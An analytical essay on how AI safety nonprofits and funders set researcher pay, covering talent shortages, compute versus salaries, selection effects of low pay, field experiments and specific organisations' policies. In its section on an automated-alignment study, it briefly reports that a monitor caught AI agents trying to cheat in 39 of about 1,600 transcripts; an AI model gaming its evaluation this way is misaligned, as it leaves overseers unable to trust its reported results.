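The admission rate doesn't show how many rejected applicants would have made good researchers. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written while Apollo, then a new safety organisation, was hiring, gives an employer's impression that many more candidates met a reasonable standard than Apollo could hire. It argues that there were enough of them to start several new organisations, and that many could get jobs at Google or Meta or already had them. If so, the field had too few jobs for the qualified people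 available.

Since then, funders have offered far more money for jobs and still complain of a shortage of talent. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that Coefficient Giving and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want done. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new organisations, says that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress" and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. Money doesn't seem to be a problem when the right person appears. Coefficient recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving.

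Both complaints can be true, because there are many capable beginners and too few people who can decide what they should work on, manage them and notice when their results are wrong. A nonprofit that can't hire a research lead also can't hire the beginners that lead would supervise. If it spends an extra $1 million a year to get a lead, who then supervises four good beginners hired at $250,000 each, it gains five researchers for $2 million. That is $400,000 each, much less than the $1 million each under the general raise. This only works if there are enough good beginners to hire, and the MATS figures suggest there are.

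### The shortage of grantmakers

Some of the most valuable people to recruit do no research themselves. Coefficient's technical safety grants more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. The team that investigates them also tripled, though it still had only three grant investigators in late 2025. The team judged that each dollar did about as much good as before. If good projects had been scarce, the extra grants should have been noticeably worse. It seems more likely that good proposals had been waiting for someone to read them, though this relies on the team's evaluation of its own grants.

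By a rough count in March 2026, 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating AI safety grants full-time. Berger planned to add about 70 staff across all of Coefficient Giving's causes this year. But in the spring, Coefficient extended a deadline for AI grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied, and it said it often hires fewer grantmakers than planned.

High pay is easier to justify for grantmakers than for almost any other role. Coefficient expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If gaining an additional grantmaker cost $1 million a year, that would be about 3% of the money they direct. Much of that money would eventually reach projects without them, so their value comes from making better grants and making them earlier. If a year's delay made $30 million of grants 10% less useful, avoiding the delay would be worth $3 million.

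Critics doubt that the delay is necessary. They argue that several well-known organisations could each take another $10 million without much investigation, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives money away with the help of grantmakers who work for a month or two. Coefficient answers that much of its staff time goes into deciding what the field lacks and finding founders to supply it, which takes far longer than judging an application. That is plausible, and it fits the shortage of founders. But the critics have a point, because a funder could make more of the easy grants before paying $1 million for another employee.

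### Salaries or computing power

A nonprofit can also get more research done by spending the money on computing power. The best recent evidence is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme. In the study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten common faults in small AI models, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time, and saw their scores on several public tests.

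For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety, who had up to eight hours to devise a method. The human ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and it took them about six hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

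Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The humans couldn't test their ideas and improve them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Every fault also had a test that a computer could score, which much of safety research lacks, especially work on models whose answers people can't easily check. A monitor found that the agents had tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the model that did so well.

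Even so, the agents cost far less than people. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. The $4 excludes the cost of the chips on which the agents trained their models. With training costs included, an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, cost about $22 per agent-hour. At that rate, the $1 million for an additional researcher would pay for about 45,000 hours of agents' work, or about 190 searches with five agents running for 48 hours.

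The nonprofit with 20 researchers could leave salaries at $250,000 and spend the $5 million on computing instead, or $250,000 per researcher. To match hiring five more people of similar ability, the computing would have to make each of the 20 researchers 25% more productive. That seems quite achievable for someone who tests training methods all day and currently waits for chips, but much less likely for someone who works on theory or already has all the computing they can use. More computing also won't keep the four researchers who are about to leave for a lab, unless they're leaving because they lack it.

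If automated research keeps improving, senior staff could become more valuable relative to junior staff. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, let agents search for methods, and then refine what the agents find. Those who can do this well are mostly the experienced researchers nonprofits already struggle to hire, and each could direct far more work than before. Junior researchers have traditionally learned by running the sort of experiments agents now run for a few dollars an hour. A nonprofit that stopped hiring junior researchers would save money at first but might have nobody to promote in five years.

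Funders could also reasonably wait before committing to higher salaries across the board, because nobody knows how good AI agents will be in two years, and a nonprofit can cut its computing budget far more easily than its staff's pay.

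## Whether lower pay selects more committed staff

A funder who could afford lab salaries might still not want to pay them. A nonprofit that pays much less than a lab attracts people who will give up money for the work, and they may be the people it wants. If so, raising pay could make its staff less committed on average. This would be a *selection effect*, a change in what kind of people apply or accept, caused by the pay on offer.

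People in effective altruism argued about this in 2022, when their organisations had recently become much richer. Those who worried about high salaries were comfortable with $80,000 but objected to organisations regularly paying more than $150,000, or more than 120% of the market rate. For AI safety researchers, those two limits are now much further apart. METR's salaries are far above $150,000 but probably well below 120% of the market rate, if that rate includes the shares labs give their staff.

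The argument for lower pay needs four premises:

1. Employers can't observe commitment well.
2. Committed people accept larger pay discounts.
3. Commitment improves the work enough to matter.
4. Low pay loses few people who are both able and committed.

Employers may struggle to judge how committed applicants are. An interviewer can probably spot someone who doesn't care at all, but telling a fairly committed applicant from a slightly more committed one is much harder, and small differences could add up over years of hiring. Applicants can also learn what to say, especially once a field has money and has written its ideas down, and faking an opinion is easier than taking a pay cut.

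Commitment probably improves the work, but how much depends on the job. Researchers at small nonprofits choose many of their own questions, and one who cares about reducing risk may pick a dull, useful question over a fascinating one. People also tend to hire others like themselves, so a few uncommitted managers could gradually change an organisation. One person who made this argument had seen two less committed colleagues disrupt the work of ten people and nearly drive out some of the best. That is a single anecdote, and the conflict may have had other causes. A manager can rely less on a researcher's motives if a computer can score the results. Trustworthiness matters more for a researcher who has to judge whether a lab's new model is dangerous and who might want a job at that lab one day.

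Accepting lower pay is much weaker evidence of commitment than it looks, because low pay also suits people who have no better offer. Someone from the wider charity world may be used to modest pay and accept it happily without caring much whether the work reduces AI risk. Defenders of lower pay replied that AI safety was too odd a cause to attract such people, who could earn the same working on climate change. That reply was fair in 2022, but it is less convincing now that MATS turns away more than nine in ten applicants.

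Generosity and good judgement are also different traits. Research led by Lucius Caviola on the general public found a correlation of only about 0.24 between people's willingness to give up resources for others and their interest in helping as effectively as possible, so either trait explains about 6% of the variation in the other. The figure is uncertain because the researchers chose questionnaire items partly for how well they predicted interest in effective altruism, which could have raised or lowered the correlation. But even if the correlation were much higher, many generous people would still choose research questions badly.

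### Three candidates

The premise that nonprofits lose few good people by offering low pay is the easiest to test with numbers. Suppose the lowest salary a person will accept is their best outside offer minus their *mission motivation*, which is the pay they would give up for the sake of the work's purpose.

| Candidate | Best outside offer | Mission motivation | Lowest acceptable salary | Offered $250,000 | Offered $500,000 |
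|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $780,000 | $300,000 | $480,000 | Refuses | Accepts |
| B | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | Accepts | Accepts |
| C | $280,000 | $50,000 | $230,000 | Accepts | Accepts |

At $250,000 the nonprofit loses A, who is highly committed, and keeps C, the least committed of the three. If it can't tell which candidates are committed and picks one at random, it has a one-in-two chance of hiring someone committed, compared with two in three at $500,000.

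A isn't greedy. By accepting $500,000, A would give up $280,000 a year. B gives up $250,000 by accepting the lower salary, and C gives up $30,000.

The nonprofit could get rid of C by cutting the salary to $210,000, but that wouldn't bring A back. No single salary attracts A and B without C, because A needs the most money of the three.

Whether a raise attracts more or less committed people depends on how commitment relates to outside offers. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) models this for public sector jobs. In the model, higher pay always attracts applicants whom other employers value more. If motivation is unrelated to outside offers, higher pay also lowers applicants' average motivation. But if each extra dollar's worth of motivation comes with more than a dollar of extra outside pay, higher pay raises both applicants' average motivation and their value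 to other employers.

The three candidates fit this rule. A and B each have motivation worth $250,000 more than C's. A's outside offer is $500,000 better than C's, so A is harder to attract than C. B's outside offer is only $220,000 better than C's, so B is slightly easier to attract than C.

Nobody has measured how AI safety researchers' commitment relates to what labs would pay them. The correlation could well be positive near the top of the field, because people who have worked on the problem for ten years have skills that labs now pay a great deal for. It could also be negative, if the researchers labs value most are those who enjoy making models more powerful.

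A lab job may also satisfy some of a person's mission motivation. Suppose A and B have offers from lab safety teams, and both think the lab work would do two-thirds as much good as the nonprofit job. They would then give up only $100,000 to work at the nonprofit, a third of what they would give up if the alternative did no good. B's lowest acceptable salary rises to $400,000 and A's to $680,000. If C's outside offer is from an ordinary software company, only C now accepts $250,000. At $500,000, B accepts again but A still does not.

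### When low pay does work as a screen

Low pay can also select committed staff very well. Suppose three people have just finished the same training programme, and each has a $400,000 offer from a lab. Their mission motivation, the most pay they would give up to work at the nonprofit, is $200,000, $160,000 and $20,000. If the nonprofit offers $400,000, all three accept. If it offers $250,000, only the two committed graduates accept, and it saves $150,000 on each.

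Lower pay selects for commitment here because the three have the same outside offer, so they differ only in how much they care. This may be roughly true of junior researchers with similar training, but it is much less true across a whole nonprofit, whose staff have very different outside offers.

A nonprofit that knew everyone's outside offer could screen A, B and C properly by offering each the same share of that amount. At 65%, A would get $507,000 and B $325,000, and both would accept. C would be offered $182,000 and refuse. But paying this way would bring back the problems of unequal pay and of people collecting outside offers.

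### What economic theory adds

Economists made the case for lower nonprofit pay well before AI safety nonprofits existed. Handy and Katz (1998) asked whether nonprofits are "getting more by paying less" in the subtitle of *The Wage Differential between Nonprofit Institutions and Corporations*. *The Moral High Ground* (2007), an article on the pay of Canadian nonprofit directors, places their argument within research on managers' preferences. The argument is that managers differ in how much they value income and perks compared with the public good their organisation provides, so when a nonprofit offers less money, those who take the job can be the ones who care most about its purpose. Dal Bó and colleagues point out that their own model predicts the same result when motivation and outside offers are unrelated.

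*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) presents the best-known model of motivated workers, in which low pay has a different role. A worker's effort determines how likely a project is to succeed. The employer pays a bonus for success, and a worker who shares the employer's mission also values success for its own sake. Effort equals the bonus plus the value the worker places on success. If the worker has no good outside offer, the best bonus for the employer is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and what it is worth to the worker, so a worker who values success more gets a smaller bonus.

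Suppose, in the model's units, that success is worth 0.6 to the employer and 0.2 to a committed worker. The employer offers the committed worker a bonus of 0.2, and the project has a 40% chance of success. A worker who cares only about money gets a larger bonus, 0.3, but has only a 30% chance of success.

Both workers would try harder for a bigger bonus, and the committed one does better on a smaller bonus only because of their commitment. A funder who compares devoted, modestly paid staff at one nonprofit with less devoted, well-paid staff at another could wrongly conclude that lower pay makes people work harder.

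Besley and Ghatak also assume that employers can see who is committed and that everyone is equally able. Their model explains why a nonprofit can pay committed people less once it has found them. It doesn't show that low pay is a good way to find them, and it leaves out people like A, whose ability has earned them a much better offer elsewhere. Besley and Ghatak do show that when profit-seeking employers become more productive and compete for staff, even fully committed workers can get better offers elsewhere. Once those offers are good enough, mission-driven employers have to raise pay to keep them. AI safety nonprofits have faced that situation since the labs became so valuable.

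There is good evidence that researchers will accept less money for work they like. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) studied biologists with postdoctoral training who had several job offers at once. Firms that let their scientists publish offered 25% less on average than firms that didn't. The discount appeared only when Stern compared offers made to the same person. This may be because the best scientists get offers with both more money and more freedom, which hides the tradeoff when different people are compared.

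Nonprofits can often offer researchers more freedom to publish than labs do. But researchers who accept lower pay for that freedom don't necessarily care about AI risk. A 25% pay cut would reduce an $800,000 package to $600,000, still more than METR's published maximum.

Most of the pay difference between nonprofits and companies comes from differences between their workers rather than from sacrifice. *Is Compassion a Good Career Move?* (2020) uses American tax data on people who changed employers. Nonprofit workers earned 5.5% less on average, and differences between workers explained 80% of that gap. The typical nonprofit worker tends to earn less wherever they work, and gives up only about 1% by working at a nonprofit. The average covers far more than small charities, and the study found a larger penalty at traditional charities than at nonprofits that sell services. Still, it suggests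 that low nonprofit pay often attracts people in C's position.

The pay difference also seems to be larger for skilled staff. DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita (2015) found that California nonprofits paid lower wages than companies did, and that the gap grew with the skill the job required. At a nonprofit with that pay pattern, the staff who are hardest to replace give up the most pay.

### Three field experiments

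Three experiments have tested how a better offer changes who applies for jobs that serve the public. None involved AI researchers, and their results seem at first to conflict.

In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. Dal Bó and colleagues randomly assigned the salary announced at each of 106 recruitment sites. It was 5,000 pesos a month, then about $500, at 65 sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. Applicants took a three-hour exam that covered reasoning, personality and public service motivation. To measure motivation, it had them rate statements about matters such as compassion and self-sacrifice.

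The higher salary attracted stronger applicants. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and scored about half a point higher on a 12-point reasoning test. They also scored higher on public service motivation. The sites with higher pay had about 26% more applicants, though that difference could have been due to chance, and the people selected were more likely to take the job. The estimated supply elasticity was roughly 2.

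These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to raise pay, but the motivation scores came from a questionnaire that was part of the job application, where people may exaggerate. The researchers had asked applicants to sign an honour code and found no sign of widespread exaggeration. The study measured who applied and who accepted, but not how well the agents later worked.

Deserranno's *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) found nearly the opposite in Uganda. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women as part-time health promoters to visit households, give basic health advice and sell products such as soap and pain relievers. Their earnings came from these sales and varied enormously. Deserranno gave different villages leaflets that described the same job but quoted different monthly earnings: "at least" 7,000 Ugandan shillings (about $2), "up to" 30,000 (about $9),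 or "up to" 200,000 (about $59).

Higher advertised earnings brought in 36% more applicants, according to a summary of *Financial Incentives as Signals* from BRAC's university. But when the leaflet mentioned the highest figure, women who had already volunteered in health were less likely to apply, while other women were more likely to. A separate test with 6,845 women helps to explain this, as those who saw the highest figure were 6.9 percentage points more likely to think the job put private goals, such as earning money, ahead of social ones.

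According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, women recruited with the highest earnings figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years than those recruited with the lowest. The women recruited with the lowest figure also performed better, doing more of the checks on mothers before and after birth that were a main part of the job. BRAC responded by presenting the job more as volunteering and saying less about earnings.

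*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Zambia's national recruitment drive for a new kind of community health worker. According to an article from the American Economic Association, the worry behind the experiment was that offering a career in the health ministry would attract people with less sense of community. In some districts, the recruitment materials emphasised career prospects. *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, an earlier version of the study, explains that the materials in the other districts emphasised benefits to the community and made the job look like existing informal health roles. The experiment varied the advertised career benefits rather than the salary, so it is only indirect evidence about pay.

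The career message did attract less public-spirited applicants on average. Among the most talented applicants, however, it brought in people who were more able and just as public-spirited, and they were the ones hired. They did better at every stage Ashraf and colleagues measured. They provided more services, more people used local health facilities, and child malnutrition fell by 25%.

### Why the experiments disagree

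| | Mexico | Uganda | Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between offers | A third more pay | Advertised earnings up to 29 times higher | Career benefits instead of community benefits |
| Choice of recruits | At random from those who passed a reasoning test | One person from two or three applicants | The most talented applicants |
| Motivation of applicants with the better offer | Higher | Lower | Lower overall, equal among the most talented |
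| Later performance | Not measured | Worse | Better |

The answer depends partly on how much applicants already know about the job. The Ugandan women learned about the job from a leaflet, and many took the earnings as a clue to what kind of job it was. In Mexico, offering a third more pay for a full-time government job probably gave people much less reason to change their minds about its purpose.

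The employers also differed in how many applicants they could choose from. BRAC's recruiter had only two or three women to pick from, so a change in who applied also changed who got the job. In Zambia the recruiters could take the best of a larger pool. Ashraf and colleagues' explanation of why this matters also applies to candidate A. A very able person has good alternatives, so if they apply for a community health job at all, they probably care about it. An employer that hires at random from a pool like Zambia's may therefore give up some commitment to get more talent, but one that hires only the most able may avoid that tradeoff.

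The relationship between ability and motivation may also differ between places. Higher pay can improve both only if people with more ability also tend to be more motivated. That was true in Mexico, but it may not be in Uganda or San Francisco.

### How far the results apply to AI researchers

The two salaries were about 88% and 117% of the 4,276 pesos a month that the Mexican applicants had earned on average in their last job. Only 14% of the applicants had a job when they applied. None of the three experiments tested anything like a nonprofit raising its pay from $250,000 to $400,000 for people who could get $800,000 at a lab, which is a move from 31% to 50% of their outside offer.

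Raising pay should be less risky for research jobs because labs pay so much more. Anyone who turns down an $800,000 lab offer for a $400,000 nonprofit job is giving up half their pay, so they are unlikely to be coming for the money. The people who can't get a better salary than $400,000 are mostly those labs wouldn't hire at that salary. Some of them will be uncommitted, and some will also be less able, which a nonprofit can test much more easily than commitment. The Zambian result therefore seems a better guide than the Ugandan one, as long as the nonprofit has enough good applicants and hires only the best of them. But labs do turn down capable people, so nonprofits will still hire some able applicants who mainly want the money.

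An experienced safety researcher also doesn't need to judge METR or Redwood by the salary it offers, because they have read its papers and may know many of its staff. The problem seen in Uganda is more likely to affect applicants who first hear of a nonprofit through a job advert, and the nonprofit can reduce it by explaining its purpose next to the salary.

Basing salaries on lab pay is riskier for jobs outside research, because an office manager or junior operations specialist could be paid far more than they could earn elsewhere. The warning about paying more than 120% of the market rate still partly applies to those jobs.

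### Effort and retention after hiring

Pay may also change how hard people work and how long they stay. Studies that don't separate these effects from pay's effect on who takes the job are easy to misread.

Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2019), in *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*, separated selection from effort in an experiment in Rwandan primary schools. They varied the type of contract in teachers' job adverts, and then separately varied the contract that the recruits worked under. Differences between teachers who answered different adverts but worked under the same contract are due to selection, while differences between teachers who answered the same advert but worked under different contracts are due to effort. The performance contracts rewarded pupils' performance, whereas a nonprofit pays a higher base salary whether or not the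 research goes well. Such a raise gives people little direct reason to work harder, although they may worry less about money or feel that their employer values them.

In the Ugandan study, women recruited with lower advertised earnings stayed longer, but all the recruits had the same job with the same chances to earn. Some of those who had read "up to 200,000 shillings" may have left because they earned far less. A nonprofit that advertises $400,000 and pays it won't lose staff for that reason.

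Low pay is more likely to make AI researchers leave sooner than stay longer. If Candidate B earns $250,000, B leaves once a lab offers more than $550,000. At $500,000, B stays until the offer passes $800,000. Outside offers usually grow as people gain experience, and the labs keep raising pay. A nonprofit that hires good researchers at low salaries may therefore first lose those who improve fastest, even though they are as committed as before.

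### Other ways to judge commitment

Low pay is worth using as a screen only if a nonprofit learns something from it that it can't learn from methods with fewer drawbacks. In a paid work trial of a few weeks, the nonprofit can observe commitment fairly directly, by seeing which problems a person chooses, whether they report results that undermine their own idea, and how they behave when the work gets tedious. But trials take up senior staff time, and people with a full-time job or a restrictive visa often can't do them.

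Past choices are also good evidence of commitment, because they are hard to fake later. Someone who worked on AI safety when it paid badly, left a lab over a disagreement, or once took a large pay cut, even if they later moved to a better-paid job, has already made a sacrifice. Deserranno used previous health volunteering as a sign of public spirit, and BRAC could have asked applicants about it without changing what it advertised. But relying on past choices favours people who have been in the field for longer. A 24-year-old, or a security expert who became interested in AI risk last year, may have no such record.

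References help a nonprofit judge an applicant's commitment if it asks former colleagues about particular decisions the applicant made, rather than how enthusiastic the applicant seemed. The field is small, so referees may be friends of the applicant or may one day want a favour from them. The nonprofit should therefore give more weight to specific examples than to warm praise.

None of these methods is very accurate alone. Defenders of lower pay are right that a financial sacrifice is separate evidence of commitment, and it becomes more useful as applicants get better at giving the expected answers. But a nonprofit can consider sacrifices applicants have already made without requiring a new one from everyone it hires.

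### People who can't afford the discount

Mission motivation, measured as the pay a person will give up, depends on how much money they can spare as well as on how much they care. Suppose B has a child and starts supporting a parent, and can now give up only $200,000 in pay, down from $300,000. B's lowest acceptable salary rises from $200,000 to $300,000. B cares about AI risk as much as before but now refuses the job at $250,000, so C is the only one of the three who accepts.

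During the 2022 argument, one participant described committed people who were supporting children, ageing parents, or a spouse who had a disability or whose visa didn't allow them to work. Student debt also makes a low salary harder to accept. Somebody with rich parents, a well-paid partner or a few million dollars of lab shares can take one much more easily. A nonprofit that treats accepting a pay cut as proof of commitment will overrate these people and miss others who care just as much.

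Some people who favoured moderate salaries wanted to make exceptions for those with dependants. But an employer that sets pay according to family circumstances may break discrimination law, and it would have to ask applicants questions that many would rather not answer. A salary high enough for most people with families avoids both problems, though it also means paying more to those who don't need it.

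A salary of $250,000 is comfortable by most standards, even in the Bay Area. Low pay is a more serious barrier at nonprofits that pay far less than METR, and for people with financial commitments based on a lab income. Someone who bought a house on a $700,000 package can't easily move to $250,000, even if they have come to believe strongly in the work.

### Evidence on AI safety staff

There seems to be no published study of whether higher pay makes AI safety staff more or less committed. People in the field can name colleagues who gave up more than 70% of their pay to join early nonprofits. Those examples show that some people will sacrifice that much, but not whether they do better research than the people who refused.

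Anthropic puts more emphasis on safety than OpenAI, but its advertised base salaries for safety jobs aren't clearly lower, and its average pay in the 2025 visa filings was higher. This is weak evidence against the idea that committed researchers will work for much less. Anthropic may have been hiring more senior people, and a company that insists on safety-minded staff has fewer people to choose from, which could push its pay up.

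METR could provide better evidence because it has raised its minimum salary so steeply. It could compare people hired before and after the raises on their blind-marked work test scores, the projects they chose, and how long they stayed. But lab pay and public interest in AI safety changed over the same period, so METR couldn't be sure that its own salaries had caused any difference. A funder who supports several nonprofits could get stronger evidence by collecting the same records from all of them and staggering any raises it pays for.

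## The pay policies nonprofits and funders have chosen

A nonprofit that can't match the best offer its staff could get can instead base pay on what they need to live on or on what they could earn elsewhere. If it uses other employers' pay, it also has to decide whether to count the shares those employers give their staff.

### Pay by need

AIM, formerly Charity Entrepreneurship, helps people found charities in fields such as global health and animal welfare. It isn't an AI safety organisation, but it has published an unusually frank account of what happened when it paid very little. Until 2026 its staff earned roughly £42,000–55,000. It has now widened the range to £40,000–90,000 in London, and adjusts pay elsewhere by half the difference in living costs.

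Each employee works through a budget that AIM never sees, then asks for a single salary figure and gives the main circumstances behind it, such as dependants, poor health or debt. AIM doesn't negotiate or question how people live, and it accepts any request that fits the policy and that it can responsibly afford. Seniority, performance and market pay don't affect the salary.

AIM restrains pay so that more money can go to charities fighting poverty or factory farming. The charities it helps to start also tend to copy its habits. But when AIM surveyed its staff in April 2026, 47% said they relied on a partner, family or friends to make ends meet, and 35% were at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their pay didn't change. At least three times in 18 months, AIM had lost its preferred candidate over about £5,000 a year. It concluded that low, flat pay had partly been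 selecting for people who could afford to work there.

Under the new policy, AIM's average salary rose by only about £10,000 and stayed well below the ceiling. Almost everyone outside AIM who heard about the policy had predicted that staff would ask for the maximum. AIM admits that the result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the people asking had all managed to live on the old salaries. Future recruits may ask for more.

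AIM's ceiling is about $120,000, less than half of METR's minimum for researchers, so an AI safety nonprofit could copy AIM's method but would have to set pay higher. The method would help with someone like candidate B in the previous section, who had a child and could no longer afford to work for $250,000, because the nonprofit could pay B more without giving everyone else a raise. But since the method ignores market pay, it wouldn't help with candidate A, who may need no more to live on than B does but has a much better outside offer.

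### A fixed discount from industry pay

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss much of the field's research, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. In 2021 it announced that it would pay 30% less than industry, meaning roughly the best offer a person could get, excluding extreme cases such as founding a company worth billions. It expected salaries to start at $150,000 and was willing to pay $315,000 to someone who could earn $450,000 elsewhere.

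To apply the rule, Lightcone has to estimate what each person could earn. It has used their previous salaries, job offers, and estimates from outsiders with industry experience. In late 2024 its core staff earned about $190,000 on average. Its chief technology officer earned the most, about $300,000, and had previously made more than $400,000.

One worry was that candidates who had to find out their market value might change their minds and take another job. Lightcone considered that a fine outcome. It had already encouraged people with offers to consider their alternatives seriously, so that both sides would be confident in the decision.

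A defender of the policy compared it to two neighbours who both want a hedge between their gardens. If one is a landscaper, charging the other the full rate seems unfair, because the landscaper wants the hedge too. A critic replied that if the whole street benefits, everyone should chip in and hire the landscaper at the normal price. The critic's version is closer to AI safety, where nearly all the benefit goes to other people, so fairness is a poor argument for the discount. Better arguments are saving money and, at least where candidates have similar outside offers, the hope of attracting committed staff.

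In late 2025, Lightcone still described 70% of industry pay as roughly its policy, but it hadn't raised salaries for quite a while and said they had drifted below that level. At the time, it had less than a month's expenses in the bank. Nothing more recent seems to be public, so the discount is probably more than 30%, by an unknown amount.

The discount can grow quickly if a nonprofit doesn't update its salaries. A nonprofit that set a salary in June 2026 at 70% of the midpoint of OpenAI's range for its self-improvement safety job, and didn't change it, would have been paying 59% of the midpoint by October.

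### The Long-Term Future Fund's version

The Long-Term Future Fund, which has supported many independent researchers, also used 70% as a rule of thumb in 2023, especially for new and unproven grantees. A fund manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry where they planned to live, and compared 70% of that with the amount requested. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount; otherwise, the manager considered changing it based on factors such as the applicant's track record.

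The fund wanted to pay people fairly and let them do useful work without a huge sacrifice, but it also wanted to save money and deter applicants who were only after the grant. It pointed out that some grantees could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at a lab. Grants also came without health insurance, an office or much security, and grantees often had to pay some work expenses from the grant.

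One reader asked why the fund compared its grantees' pay with industry rather than universities. Another replied that much of a professor's reward is prestige and tenure, which a fund can't provide.

In practice, the amounts varied widely. Six months of support could be $6,000 for someone starting a research group in Buenos Aires or almost $70,000 for someone working on AI governance. One researcher received $220,000 for a year, and another received $100,000 for two years. A grant may not have been a person's only income.

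Under the rule, fund managers were more likely to reduce a request that seemed too high than to increase one that seemed too low. Two equally good researchers could receive very different pay because one was too modest to ask for more. Applicants who knew about the 70% figure had an advantage over those who didn't, so publishing it probably helped some grantees more than a small raise would have.

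The fund doesn't seem to have published a newer version of the rule, and it is unclear whether it still uses 70%.

### Matching base salary but not shares

METR says its base salaries are competitive with those of the top labs, which is mostly true, but it has no shares to offer. It doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it matches only base salary. One attraction is that people pay for their mortgages and childcare out of their salaries, so a researcher can leave a lab for METR without spending less each month. They give up shares they might not have been able to sell for years. The policy is also easier to run than Lightcone's, because the labs advertise their base salaries but not the value of their shares.

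The drawback is that people give up very different proportions of their pay. Suppose a lab offers a junior researcher $320,000 in salary and $80,000 a year in shares, and a senior researcher $500,000 in salary and $1 million in shares.

| Nonprofit's policy | Junior researcher | Senior researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 30% below the lab's base salary | $224,000 | $350,000 |
| The lab's base salary | $320,000 | $500,000 |
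| 30% below the lab's total compensation | $280,000 | $1,050,000 |
| *Lab's total compensation* | *$400,000* | *$1,500,000* |

A nonprofit that matches a lab's base salary but not its shares pays the junior researcher 20% less than the lab would and the senior one 67% less. Matching base salary pays more than offering total compensation minus 30% only when shares make up less than 30% of the lab's package. METR's policy is therefore fairly generous to junior staff but much less so to the research leads whom nonprofits find hardest to hire. METR can narrow the gap by paying exceptional people above its published range.

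The table also shows that a phrase like "30% below industry" means little unless it is clear which parts of pay are included. For the senior researcher, leaving out shares makes a difference of $700,000 a year.

### Paying senior researchers most of what a lab would

*How to actually spend billions on AI safety*, an essay from the blog The Counterfactual, proposes going further. It notes that companies such as OpenAI and Meta drew the best machine learning researchers out of universities by offering up to five times their salaries, and argues that safety organisations should now use high pay to recruit from those companies. It estimates that most senior researchers who work on making models more powerful earn $500,000–1 million a year. Nonprofits probably couldn't match the rare offers of $250 million, but the essay argues that competitive packages in the normal range, together with more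 important work, could persuade enough people to move. It also proposes buying computing clusters for safety research.

The essay gives no source for its estimate, but it is consistent with an informal figure from late 2025 of about $900,000 a year in cash and shares for senior technical staff at OpenAI. Berger's remark that safety staff at the big companies can receive millions suggests that the very best people would cost more.

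Funders could afford to pay 100 such researchers $750,000 each. That would cost $75 million a year, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. But a nonprofit whose existing staff earn $400,000 would face the problem of unequal pay described earlier. A new organisation could avoid it, because it would have no existing staff to compare themselves with the recruits. No AI safety nonprofit seems to have publicly adopted this policy for its whole staff.

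The comparison with universities is also weaker than it looks. The companies offered professors several times what they earned, while a nonprofit following this proposal would offer lab researchers about what they already earn. That would remove the pay cut but give them no financial reason to move, and the lab could respond with a raise. So the proposal would mainly help recruit people who already want to leave but are unwilling to take a pay cut. There may be quite a few of them, but the essay gives no estimate. It also allocates most of its hypothetical billions to media campaigns and politics, on the grounds that research probably couldn't absorb the money.

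Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue the opposite in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, first published in *Nature*. They urge universities and "mission-driven labs" not to compete with technology companies on pay. Their main argument is that teams, rather than lone geniuses, do the most important science. They cite a study of papers published between 1900 and 2011, which found that larger collaborations had more impact, and examples such as the international team that first detected gravitational waves. They also argue that a strong institution outlasts its members and spreads power among committees and reviewers.

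Sanders and Schneier would raise pay for graduate students and junior researchers and limit its growth for stars, the opposite of what the companies do. To keep senior people, they would offer freedom to publish, credit for work that serves the public, and protection from political and corporate interference.

Their evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion. Large teams may well produce better papers, but a team needs someone who knows what to work on, and AI safety is short of such people. Paying a lot for a research lead who can supervise several beginners, as in the earlier example, is a way to build a team. The advice to spend more on juniors also makes more sense for universities, which are losing young researchers to industry, than for AI safety, which has plenty of capable beginners.

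Sanders and Schneier are more convincing about what nonprofits can offer besides money. A nonprofit that matches a lab's pay but tells its senior researchers what to work on and keeps their results private has given up the advantage over labs that costs it the least money. METR has moved some way towards the pay structure that Sanders and Schneier recommend. Since 2024 its lowest advertised salary for researchers has risen much faster than its highest, although even the lowest is far above what most universities pay.

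### What Coefficient Giving has said

As the first section explained, Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to consider higher salaries but has ruled out matching frontier labs' total compensation for its own staff. It doesn't appear to have published a rule on what grantees may pay, such as a maximum salary or a percentage of industry pay. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* offers applicants a budget template with general guidance, which may cover salaries.

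Researchers' pay normally counts as a direct cost, so the usual 15% cap on indirect costs doesn't restrict it. But a nonprofit may exceed the cap if it pays much more for a finance director or a head of personnel.

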